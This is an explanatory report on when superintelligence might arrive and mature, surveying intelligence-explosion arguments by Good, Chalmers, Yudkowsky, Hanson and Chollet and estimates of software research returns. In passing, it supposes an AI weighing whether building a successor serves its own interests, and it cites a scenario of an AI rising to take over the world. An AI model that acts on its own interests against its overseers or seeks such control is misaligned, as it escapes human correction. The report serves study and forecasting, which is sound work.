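# When superintelligence might mature, and how fast AI could improve itself

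## What superintelligence, its maturity and self-improvement mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, but leading AI companies are trying to build one, and forecasts of when the first will appear run from 2027 to past 2050. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about a feedback loop. AI research is a cognitive task, so AI that is good at it can help build better AI, which can then help build AI that is better still. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a loop would leave human intelligence far behind, but people still disagree about how fast it would run and where it would stop. Where it stops affects when superintelligence would become a mature technology, a date that forecasters give much less often.

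The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines "much better" in its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The gap between a superintelligence and the best human must be at least twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human 130, the threshold would be 190. The "median professional" is a hypothetical typical person from a wide population who has trained for the job. Otherwise, the threshold would depend on how selective each profession is.

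*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence more strictly. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because with later tools they could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. A system could meet the first definition without meeting this one, so two forecasters who give different dates may only be using different definitions. It is hard to say how long a system would meet only the first definition, since Genewein and colleagues count millions of cooperating copies as one system, and copying software is easy.

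Under both definitions, a superintelligence must have broad abilities. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else, so it doesn't qualify. Many writers instead forecast "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but the term doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, while the AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term in favour of more precise milestones.

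### The milestones before superintelligence

Most of these milestones are defined by what a company would give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system writes the programs that research needs, but people may still have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill that forecasters call research taste.

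The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has that skill too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought a SAR was likely to arrive during 2027. Computing power matters as well as skill, because an AI that needed a whole data centre to match the best researcher would replace hardly anyone. In the 2025 version of the model, a SAR had to do its work on 1% of the company's computing power, on top of a 5% allowance for coding.

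Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in law and medicine as well as computing, and could automate all white-collar work. AI research is one of those tasks, so a TED-AI would ordinarily be able to do a SAR's job too, which is why SAR comes earlier in the sequence. The forecasts are weak on how much earlier, because the AI Futures Project describes its own conversion from research skill to general skill as very rough. Superintelligence comes last and is much better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

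### Arrival, takeoff and maturity

People often mean different events by "AI timelines". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the first system with a specified ability, the end of human involvement in AI research, the first effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Asking when superintelligence matures requires distinguishing three quantities.

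Arrival is the date when the first superintelligent system exists. Takeoff is the length of time from AI that can take over AI research to superintelligence. Some forecasters measure it from the Automated Coder and others from the SAR, so they can report different takeoffs for the same course of events. Maturity is also a date, and neither arrival nor takeoff determines it.

Suppose Ines and Karl both expect the first superintelligence in 2032, a year after the first SAR, so they agree on arrival and takeoff. Ines expects maturity in 2040 because she thinks the new system will find most of the remaining improvements within a few years, and that businesses and governments will adopt it as quickly as they adopted smartphones. Karl expects maturity in 2070. He thinks each further step will need new kinds of chips, new factories to make them and long physical experiments, and that hospitals,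 courts and power companies will take a generation to reorganise around the result. A survey that asked only when superintelligence will arrive would miss this disagreement. Ines expects the technology to have been mature for ten years by 2050, while Karl expects it to be less than halfway from arrival to maturity.

There is no agreed definition of "mature superintelligence". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely, and he grants in a footnote that there may be no single launch, only a gradual process of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. The nearest established idea is his older notion of technological maturity, which a civilisation reaches when its capabilities give it economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. That standard is very demanding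 and covers all technology, so a superintelligence might stop improving long before anyone had built most of what it could design.

This report therefore uses "maturity" more narrowly, to mean the stage at which superintelligence is in use at scale and further effort improves it little. A system that had stopped improving but ran only inside one company's laboratory would not be mature, nor would one that everybody used but that was still getting many times better each year. Jet airliners meet both conditions, since they are used all over the world and fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s.

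The first half of the definition is hard to apply because progress can level off for several reasons. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates the limits of intelligence itself from lower ceilings, such as the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, or shortcomings in the AI that began the self-improvement. At one of these lower ceilings, superintelligence could look mature for years, and people at the time would have trouble telling whether progress had ended or would resume once somebody found a different kind of chip or algorithm.

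### How AI improves today

Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it produces good outputs on a huge body of examples and exercises. This takes an enormous amount of computing power, which the field calls "compute". More training compute has generally produced more capable models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5. Together, these account for the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs over the past decade.

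Better software is the other source of progress. It includes better algorithms and better training data. The data may account for most of the gains, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In one of the essay's examples, a technique called distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, preserved 97% of an early language model's abilities with 3% of the original training compute.

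Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a developer needs 100 units of compute to train a model, and a new method then achieves the same result with 50, the original 100 units can do what once took 200. Effective compute has doubled on the same hardware.

Estimates of how fast effective compute grows differ widely, mainly because nobody can measure software progress well. Genewein and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year and arrive at total growth of about tenfold a year, which they call conservative. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software alone, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Using that best guess in Genewein and colleagues' calculation raises the growth in effective compute to nearly fortyfold a year.

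Software efficiency is also a simplified concept, because the value of an innovation can depend on the size of the training run. The essay reports an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. No single number for software efficiency can capture that difference, and some of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas may come from a few old ideas that help more as runs get bigger.

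New software comes from research, in which people propose ideas, write code, run experiments on chips and interpret the results. An Automated Coder would take over the coding, and a SAR would take over the rest of the human work. Research would still require chips in either case, so it is important to know what companies use them for.

Training compute, in the strict sense, is used for the final run that produces a released model. Experiment compute is used for the trial runs, tests of ideas and unreleased models that come before it. Inference compute runs finished models for paying customers or the company's own staff. Popular accounts tend to leave out the experiments, although they appear to be the larger part of development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that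 OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The remainder includes some things besides experiments, such as generating training data. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending. Inference is a large expense too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on research and development compute.

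Once AI does the research, the boundary between these uses shifts, because running a finished model as a researcher takes inference compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company with automated research would spend only 5–10% of its compute on running its AI researchers and 35% on their experiments.

### Self-improvement and the shapes of growth

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, with or without humans taking part. It includes more than a program rewriting its own code. For example, a model contributes when it produces training data for its successor, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this is happening now.

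An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement can happen without one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that AI might instead surpass humans gradually, overtaking them one skill at a time at a steady rate. In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates through better software alone, while the stock of computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay the same.

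How much growth accelerates depends on the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. In exponential growth the doubling time is constant, so something that doubles every 12 months is four times its original size after two years and about a thousand times after ten. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows how many months a quantity takes to reach a given size when the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

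| Size | Every doubling takes 12 months | Doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3… months | Doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5… months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 times | 36 | 22 | 21 |
| 16 times | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
| About 1,000 times | 120 | 35 | just under 24 |
| About 1 million times | 240 | 43 | just under 24 |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings there are. On a graph, the curve rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line at month 24. This line is called a vertical asymptote, and it is what "singularity" means in mathematics. The middle column also grows faster than exponentially, but its doublings shorten more gradually, and its curve has a finite value at every date. So evidence that AI progress is speeding up is not yet evidence of a singularity.

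Effective compute is an input, so a forecaster can predict its growth correctly and still be wrong about how abilities will grow. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute brings exponential growth in abilities, merely steady growth, or something in between.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a model with an asymptote must stop being true before the date of the asymptote. Some resource runs short or the remaining improvements run out, and growth slows. The curve then looks like a stretched S, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Superintelligence could arrive anywhere on the steep part, but it matures only on the flat part, so the date of maturity depends on how high the limit is as well as how fast AI improves. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess that once AI has fully automated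 AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it nears its limits. At a tenfold gain per year, that would take 6 to 16 years. Their range covers only software and leaves out the time the rest of the world would need to put the result to use.

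## The argument that machines would improve machines ever faster

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, was writing about self-improving machines by 1959. In a report from that year, which Stafforini quotes, he expected that people would put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned this into an argument with four steps:

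1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) states it explicitly in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a better designer than people, can design a better machine. The new machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it.

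In this reasoning, each machine builds a better one, but the reasoning doesn't specify how much better or how long that takes. For progress to accelerate, each machine must improve on the last by enough, and soon enough. All four cases in the table fit Good's four steps.

| Gain in each round | Time each round takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%… | 1 year | Never gets more than about 21% above the start |
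| 10% | 1, 2, 4, 8… years | 2.6 times the start after ten rounds, which take 1,023 years |
| 10% | 1 year | Doubles about every seven years |
| 10% | 12, 6, 3, 1.5… months | Passes every finite level within two years |

Chalmers uses the shrinking gains in the top row as his example of diminishing returns. In the second row, improvement continues forever but keeps slowing down. The third row shows ordinary exponential growth. Only the last row shows an explosion, though its gains are no bigger than those in the two rows above it.

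The loop can also fail if a system gets better at its tasks without getting better at making improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, stresses that this can happen. For example, a company might produce a series of better models without improving the recipe it uses to train them. Good's definition rules this out because his machine surpasses people at everything, including design, but a real system could surpass people at other tasks and not at design.

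### Early models of faster hardware

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked on the "soon enough" part in 1985. As Chalmers describes the argument, computer speed doubles every two years, and at some point AI as capable as a human takes over the design of processors. After the next doubling, the AI designers run twice as fast, even if they are no more intelligent, so they finish two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the whole infinite series fits into four years.

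Solomonoff and later the roboticist Hans Moravec expressed this feedback in differential equations, which relate how fast a quantity grows to how large it already is. In their models, AI labour speeds up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces back to them a central assumption of recent economic models, that the supply of research labour grows with the technology the labour improves.

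The four-year schedule holds only if each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the last, but the easier improvements probably come first. It also requires that nothing except thinking takes time, but a designer who works a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory to make the chip. Yudkowsky published a version of the schedule in a 1996 essay, which he later marked obsolete.

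### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers set out the argument in steps so that critics could say exactly which one they rejected. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. These claims hold only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

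In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still expect no superintelligence until well after 2100. Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

His case for AI+ depends on people building the first AI with a method they can extend to make more intelligent systems. Some methods are hard to extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have cleverer children just by getting better at reproducing. A more accurate computer copy of a brain is still only as clever as the original. Machine learning is easier to extend because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers build today's leading systems with machine learning, so this premise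 looks stronger than it did in 2010.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is weaker. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, so the thesis only has to hold for that long. But "10% more intelligent" means little without a scale for intelligence. Chalmers grants that the argument can succeed on one measure and fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first, on which repeated doublings become equal steps.

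Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in ability between them was fairly small, but it was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, because it shows that a small advantage in ability can matter a great deal when there is a major invention to be made, but gives little indication of how much the next advantage of the same size would matter after that. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the underlying growth assumptions as scientifically implausible and argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

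Chalmers divides the obstacles into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles** keep the loop from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might already be near the upper limit, people might be unable to create anything cleverer than themselves, or returns might diminish. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these.
- **Correlation obstacles** leave the loop running but make it less important. Programming ability might explode, for instance, without much improvement in science or politics.
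- **Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives. People might not want to build such systems, governments might ban them, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its own interests.

Chalmers thought that if an explosion did not happen, motives would be the most likely reason. A forecast based only on technical trends leaves motives out.

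### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replaced the yes-or-no question with a quantitative one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking an AI gets back if it puts its thinking into better algorithms or more computing power.

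Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, to show why the size of the return on each improvement isn't enough to predict how fast AI would improve. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. On the day of the test, *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fragments left by earlier fissions. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI.

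He describes three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", *k* is below 1, each further gain is much harder to achieve than the last, and self-improvement soon stalls. In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, without first building chip factories.

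Each doubling of computing power adds only a roughly constant amount to a given chess program's rating, which fits the view that self-improvement would fizzle out. Yudkowsky puts more weight on human evolution, which provides some evidence against that view. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain doesn't seem to have become drastically harder. But he grants that selection for intelligence almost certainly became stronger over that period, so we can't conclude from the fossil record that improvement became easier. Natural selection is also very different from a company's research department.

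Yudkowsky also thinks Good required more abilities than a machine needs to start an intelligence explosion. An AI that is very good at computer science could start one even if it were poor at, say, charming people. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is based on the same reasoning.

### Hanson's objection: many contributors

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build better ones still. By 1968 Engelbart's team had shown the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could have pulled ahead of the world by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his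 funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He expects AI to develop in the same way. In notes of a conversation from Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, he compares AI insights to innovations by companies. Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but not in every other industry. *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) adds that it is rare for an advance to be sudden and large, to improve many abilities, or to be powerful and kept secret for long by one project. One reader replied that the first two probably go together, because an ability to self-improve would itself produce fast progress. If so, all three are more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

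Yudkowsky's main reply is that whether one party pulls far ahead depends on how easily improvements spread. Knowledge spreads between countries, so no country pulls far ahead of the rest. Genetic improvements in early humans never reached chimpanzees, and the gap kept widening. An AI project could pull ahead in the same way if its improvements were of no use to its rivals. However, he conceded that sharing open-source chess programs had sped up progress in chess, and that this moved him towards Hanson's view.

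Much of this dispute is about whether one project could pull ahead of all the others, which is a separate question from whether AI progress as a whole would accelerate. Hanson has forecast that the world economy could double every one to twelve months once machines can replace skilled workers. If progress needs thousands of contributors, they could be copies of an AI researcher, provided there are enough chips to run them.

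Another of Hanson's objections applies to accelerating progress whether one project leads or thousands share it. Economies are full of loops in which two things speed each other up, yet total growth has usually stayed exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that leaves out everything that slows such a loop down will predict an explosion too easily. Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has so many visible flaws that correcting them would speed up the cognitive part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that you can notice a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He was right about the logic, since knowing that something can be improved doesn't tell us how much effort the improvement will take.

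Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed less about speed than their debate might suggest. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI that goes from being unimportant to taking over the world within about a week. Yudkowsky answered that it might take some years to reach the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

### Chollet's objection: intelligence needs an environment

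The AI researcher François Chollet published *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017. In his own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that people's environment currently holds them back more than their brains do. He adds that this larger system, civilisation, has long been improving itself without exploding. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expects self-improving AI to meet the same bottlenecks and diminishing returns, and so to progress at a roughly linear pace, as he thinks science does.

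Chalmers had already shown that the argument doesn't require general intelligence. It needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and that is linked to other abilities people care about. The point about the environment is harder to answer. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responds partly that humans already have the kind of power over their surroundings that Chollet finds implausible, at least from a chimpanzee's point of view. This shows that better brains can matter enormously. But people with modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone built a city, so brains alone weren't enough.

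Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives a better explanation of why civilisation has not improved itself explosively. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent. He cites Go as evidence of how fast AI can progress, since it improved very quickly at the game even without improving its own design. But Go is a favourable case, because a program can play itself millions of times and get each result immediately, whereas an AI researcher may have to wait weeks for a training run.

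A simpler objection is that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that sixty years after Good's paper no system had shown sustained self-improvement, and that people had designed every major new architecture of 2023–2025. This counts against the view that an explosion was due by then, but much less against Good's argument, which applies only once a machine can design AI better than people can.

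### What remains to be measured

The argument supports the conclusion that if AI becomes better than people at AI research, and nobody stops it, it can build systems that people could not have built unaided. That makes it reasonable to expect superintelligence eventually, but we can't infer from it whether the process will take two years or two centuries. People who accepted the argument have had to guess the dates, often badly. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in a 1996 essay that a singularity would occur by 2021.

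A better estimate needs numbers that the argument leaves open. The most important is the return on research effort, which determines whether AI researchers can improve faster than the problems get harder. The length of each round matters almost as much, as the Chicago reactor shows. Both depend on how much research can speed up without more chips, and on how much of the work still has to wait for people.

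## Research returns against harder problems: the growth equation

Economists faced a version of this question long before AI companies did. Adding researchers produces more ideas, but new ideas also get harder to find, and growth depends on which effect is stronger. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation, and several recent models of self-improving AI start from it. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is:

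increase in *A* per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, which in these models means the efficiency of AI software. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that represents how productive each researcher is. The outcome depends mainly on the exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta).

λ allows for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes try the same idea or get in each other's way, so twice as many people usually achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 0.6, doubling the team multiplies its output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

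β allows for ideas that get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve software by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the team's yearly percentage gain by 29%, so the next doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

A team can keep its pace only by growing, and the ratio *r* = λ/β determines by how much. Each time software doubles, research labour must rise by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), or the next doubling will take longer. Labour must double if *r* is 1, quadruple if *r* is 0.5, and rise by 41% if *r* is 2. Researchers can try to measure *r* because it is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

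In the economy as a whole, *r* seems to be low. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed much more research over time to sustain the same rate of progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts the 2020 paper's estimate of *r* for the whole US economy at about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. If *r* is 0.32, research effort has to grow almost ninefold for productivity to double. Jones suggested that economies kept growing anyway because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

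### When AI supplies the researchers

People take decades to raise and train, so better software does little to increase their number. AI researchers are easier to multiply. If new software halves the compute that each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour then equals the stock of compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, *A*. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives:

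increase in *A* per year = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

In a software intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed, so *A* is the only term on the right-hand side that changes. Progress accelerates if the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when *r* is above 1.

Each doubling of software now automatically doubles research labour. To keep pace as problems get harder, labour must rise by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). When *r* is above 1, that factor is less than 2, so labour grows faster than the problems get harder, which is why the threshold is 1.

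Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio. The threshold is 1 either way, but other values differ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. All the values below are ratios.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

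| λ | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to about 1,000 times | Time to about 1 million times | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 7 years | 21 years | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years | None |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |

At first it matters little whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.2. A thousandfold gain takes 7 years at 0.8 and 3.7 years at 1.2. A millionfold gain takes 21 years at 0.8 and 5.6 years at 1.2. Less than two years after that, the curve for 1.2 reaches its vertical asymptote, while at 0.8 the growth rate keeps falling.

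Progress doesn't stop when *r* is below 1, and it can be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives an example in which *r* is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles one month after full automation. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about thirty times as efficient in a little under a year.

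### Estimating *r*

If software efficiency and research labour have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the first rate divided by the second. If efficiency doubled every year while research labour doubled every two years, *r* would be 2. Estimating *r* therefore requires records of how much the software improved and how much research went into it, and good records of either are rare.

The best evidence comes from chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each improvement adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It found an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is only about one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data don't rule out a value above it. Chess is also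 a narrow problem that programmers had worked on for decades, and easy improvements may have been scarcer there than in AI.

For other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it estimated research effort from the number of people publishing in the field. Eth and Davidson rely heavily on these estimates and give most weight to image recognition, where the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The median estimate of *r* there is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 1.6 for reinforcement learning (programs that learn by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation.

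All these numbers come from years when compute was growing quickly. Researchers could run larger experiments each year and look for methods that work only at larger scales. With fixed hardware they would lose both advantages, so Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* to between about 0.5 and 2. They think an explosion is fairly likely if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it, but they aren't confident. Epoch AI is more cautious. It finds an *r* above 1 very plausible, but doesn't consider the data strong evidence that software alone could sustain accelerating growth, because hardware and software have historically improved together.

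Ho and Whitfill returned to the question for Epoch AI in 2025, added language models, and measured research by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% range of 1.1 to 3.2 is entirely above the threshold.

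This is weaker evidence for an explosion than it first appears, because the papers leave out ideas that language models take from other fields. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill therefore also collected figures from OpenAI for 2022–2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill give compute about twice the weight of labour, and with those weights *r* is about 0.96. These figures leave out universities, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Research effort there probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

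*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate of *r* for efficiency on a fixed set of tasks: 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. These data don't clearly show whether *r* is above or below 1.

### A simulation of the loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use the growth equation to estimate how much progress an explosion would bring. They imagine a company whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. They run the model many times with randomly chosen inputs.

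Their median for *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reach it by adjusting the image-recognition estimate five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
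| Researchers have no larger hardware for which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits before the explosion starts | 1.2 |

Each of these steps involves judgement. The first adjustment, for instance, converts an improvement in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying *r* by about 1.7, studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden choose 2. Without that step, the other adjustments would give an *r* of about 0.6.

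Another input is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software progress becomes when the AI takes over. The company has 900 times as much research labour as before, but much of it is duplicated or has to wait for experiments. In a simple calculation with Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, running 30 copies in parallel makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each copy think 30 times as fast multiplies this by 5.5, for a total of about 15. In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates that imply a tenfold speed-up when asked directly and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden deliberately choose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

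They also have to estimate how far software efficiency can improve. They get the range given earlier, 6 to 16 factors of ten, by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, and they assume that the AI in their scenario takes 10^28 operations to train. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a ten-thousandfold improvement, give or take a factor of a hundred. They guess that software could become more efficient than the brain by another 4 to 10 factors of ten, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and because evolution had to build the brain out of slow cells. They describe much of this as guesswork.

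The results are in years of AI progress at the recent overall rate. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of that rate, so three years of progress from software alone would take six years at the usual pace of software improvement. For comparison, they count three years from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first version of ChatGPT.

| Amount of progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
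|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more, full simulation | 57% | 41% |
| 3 years or more, initial speed-up alone | 60% | 21% |
| 10 years or more, full simulation | 18% | 12% |
| 10 years or more, initial speed-up alone | 17% | 0% |

The rows for the initial speed-up alone are calculated from Davidson and Houlden's range of speed-ups, with *r* fixed at exactly 1 and no ceiling, so the pace never changes after the first day. Over a full year, these rows almost match the simulation, because the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. So the finding that three years of progress would probably fit into one depends mostly on the guess that research starts out 2 to 32 times as fast. The feedback loop matters much more over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for every run that reaches ten years' progress.

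In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. With their median values, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, when software has become about 70 times as efficient. Progress slows over the remaining five-sixths, about nine factors of ten. On these assumptions, most of the improvement on the way to maturity happens after progress has peaked in speed, although the pace can stay well above today's for some time.

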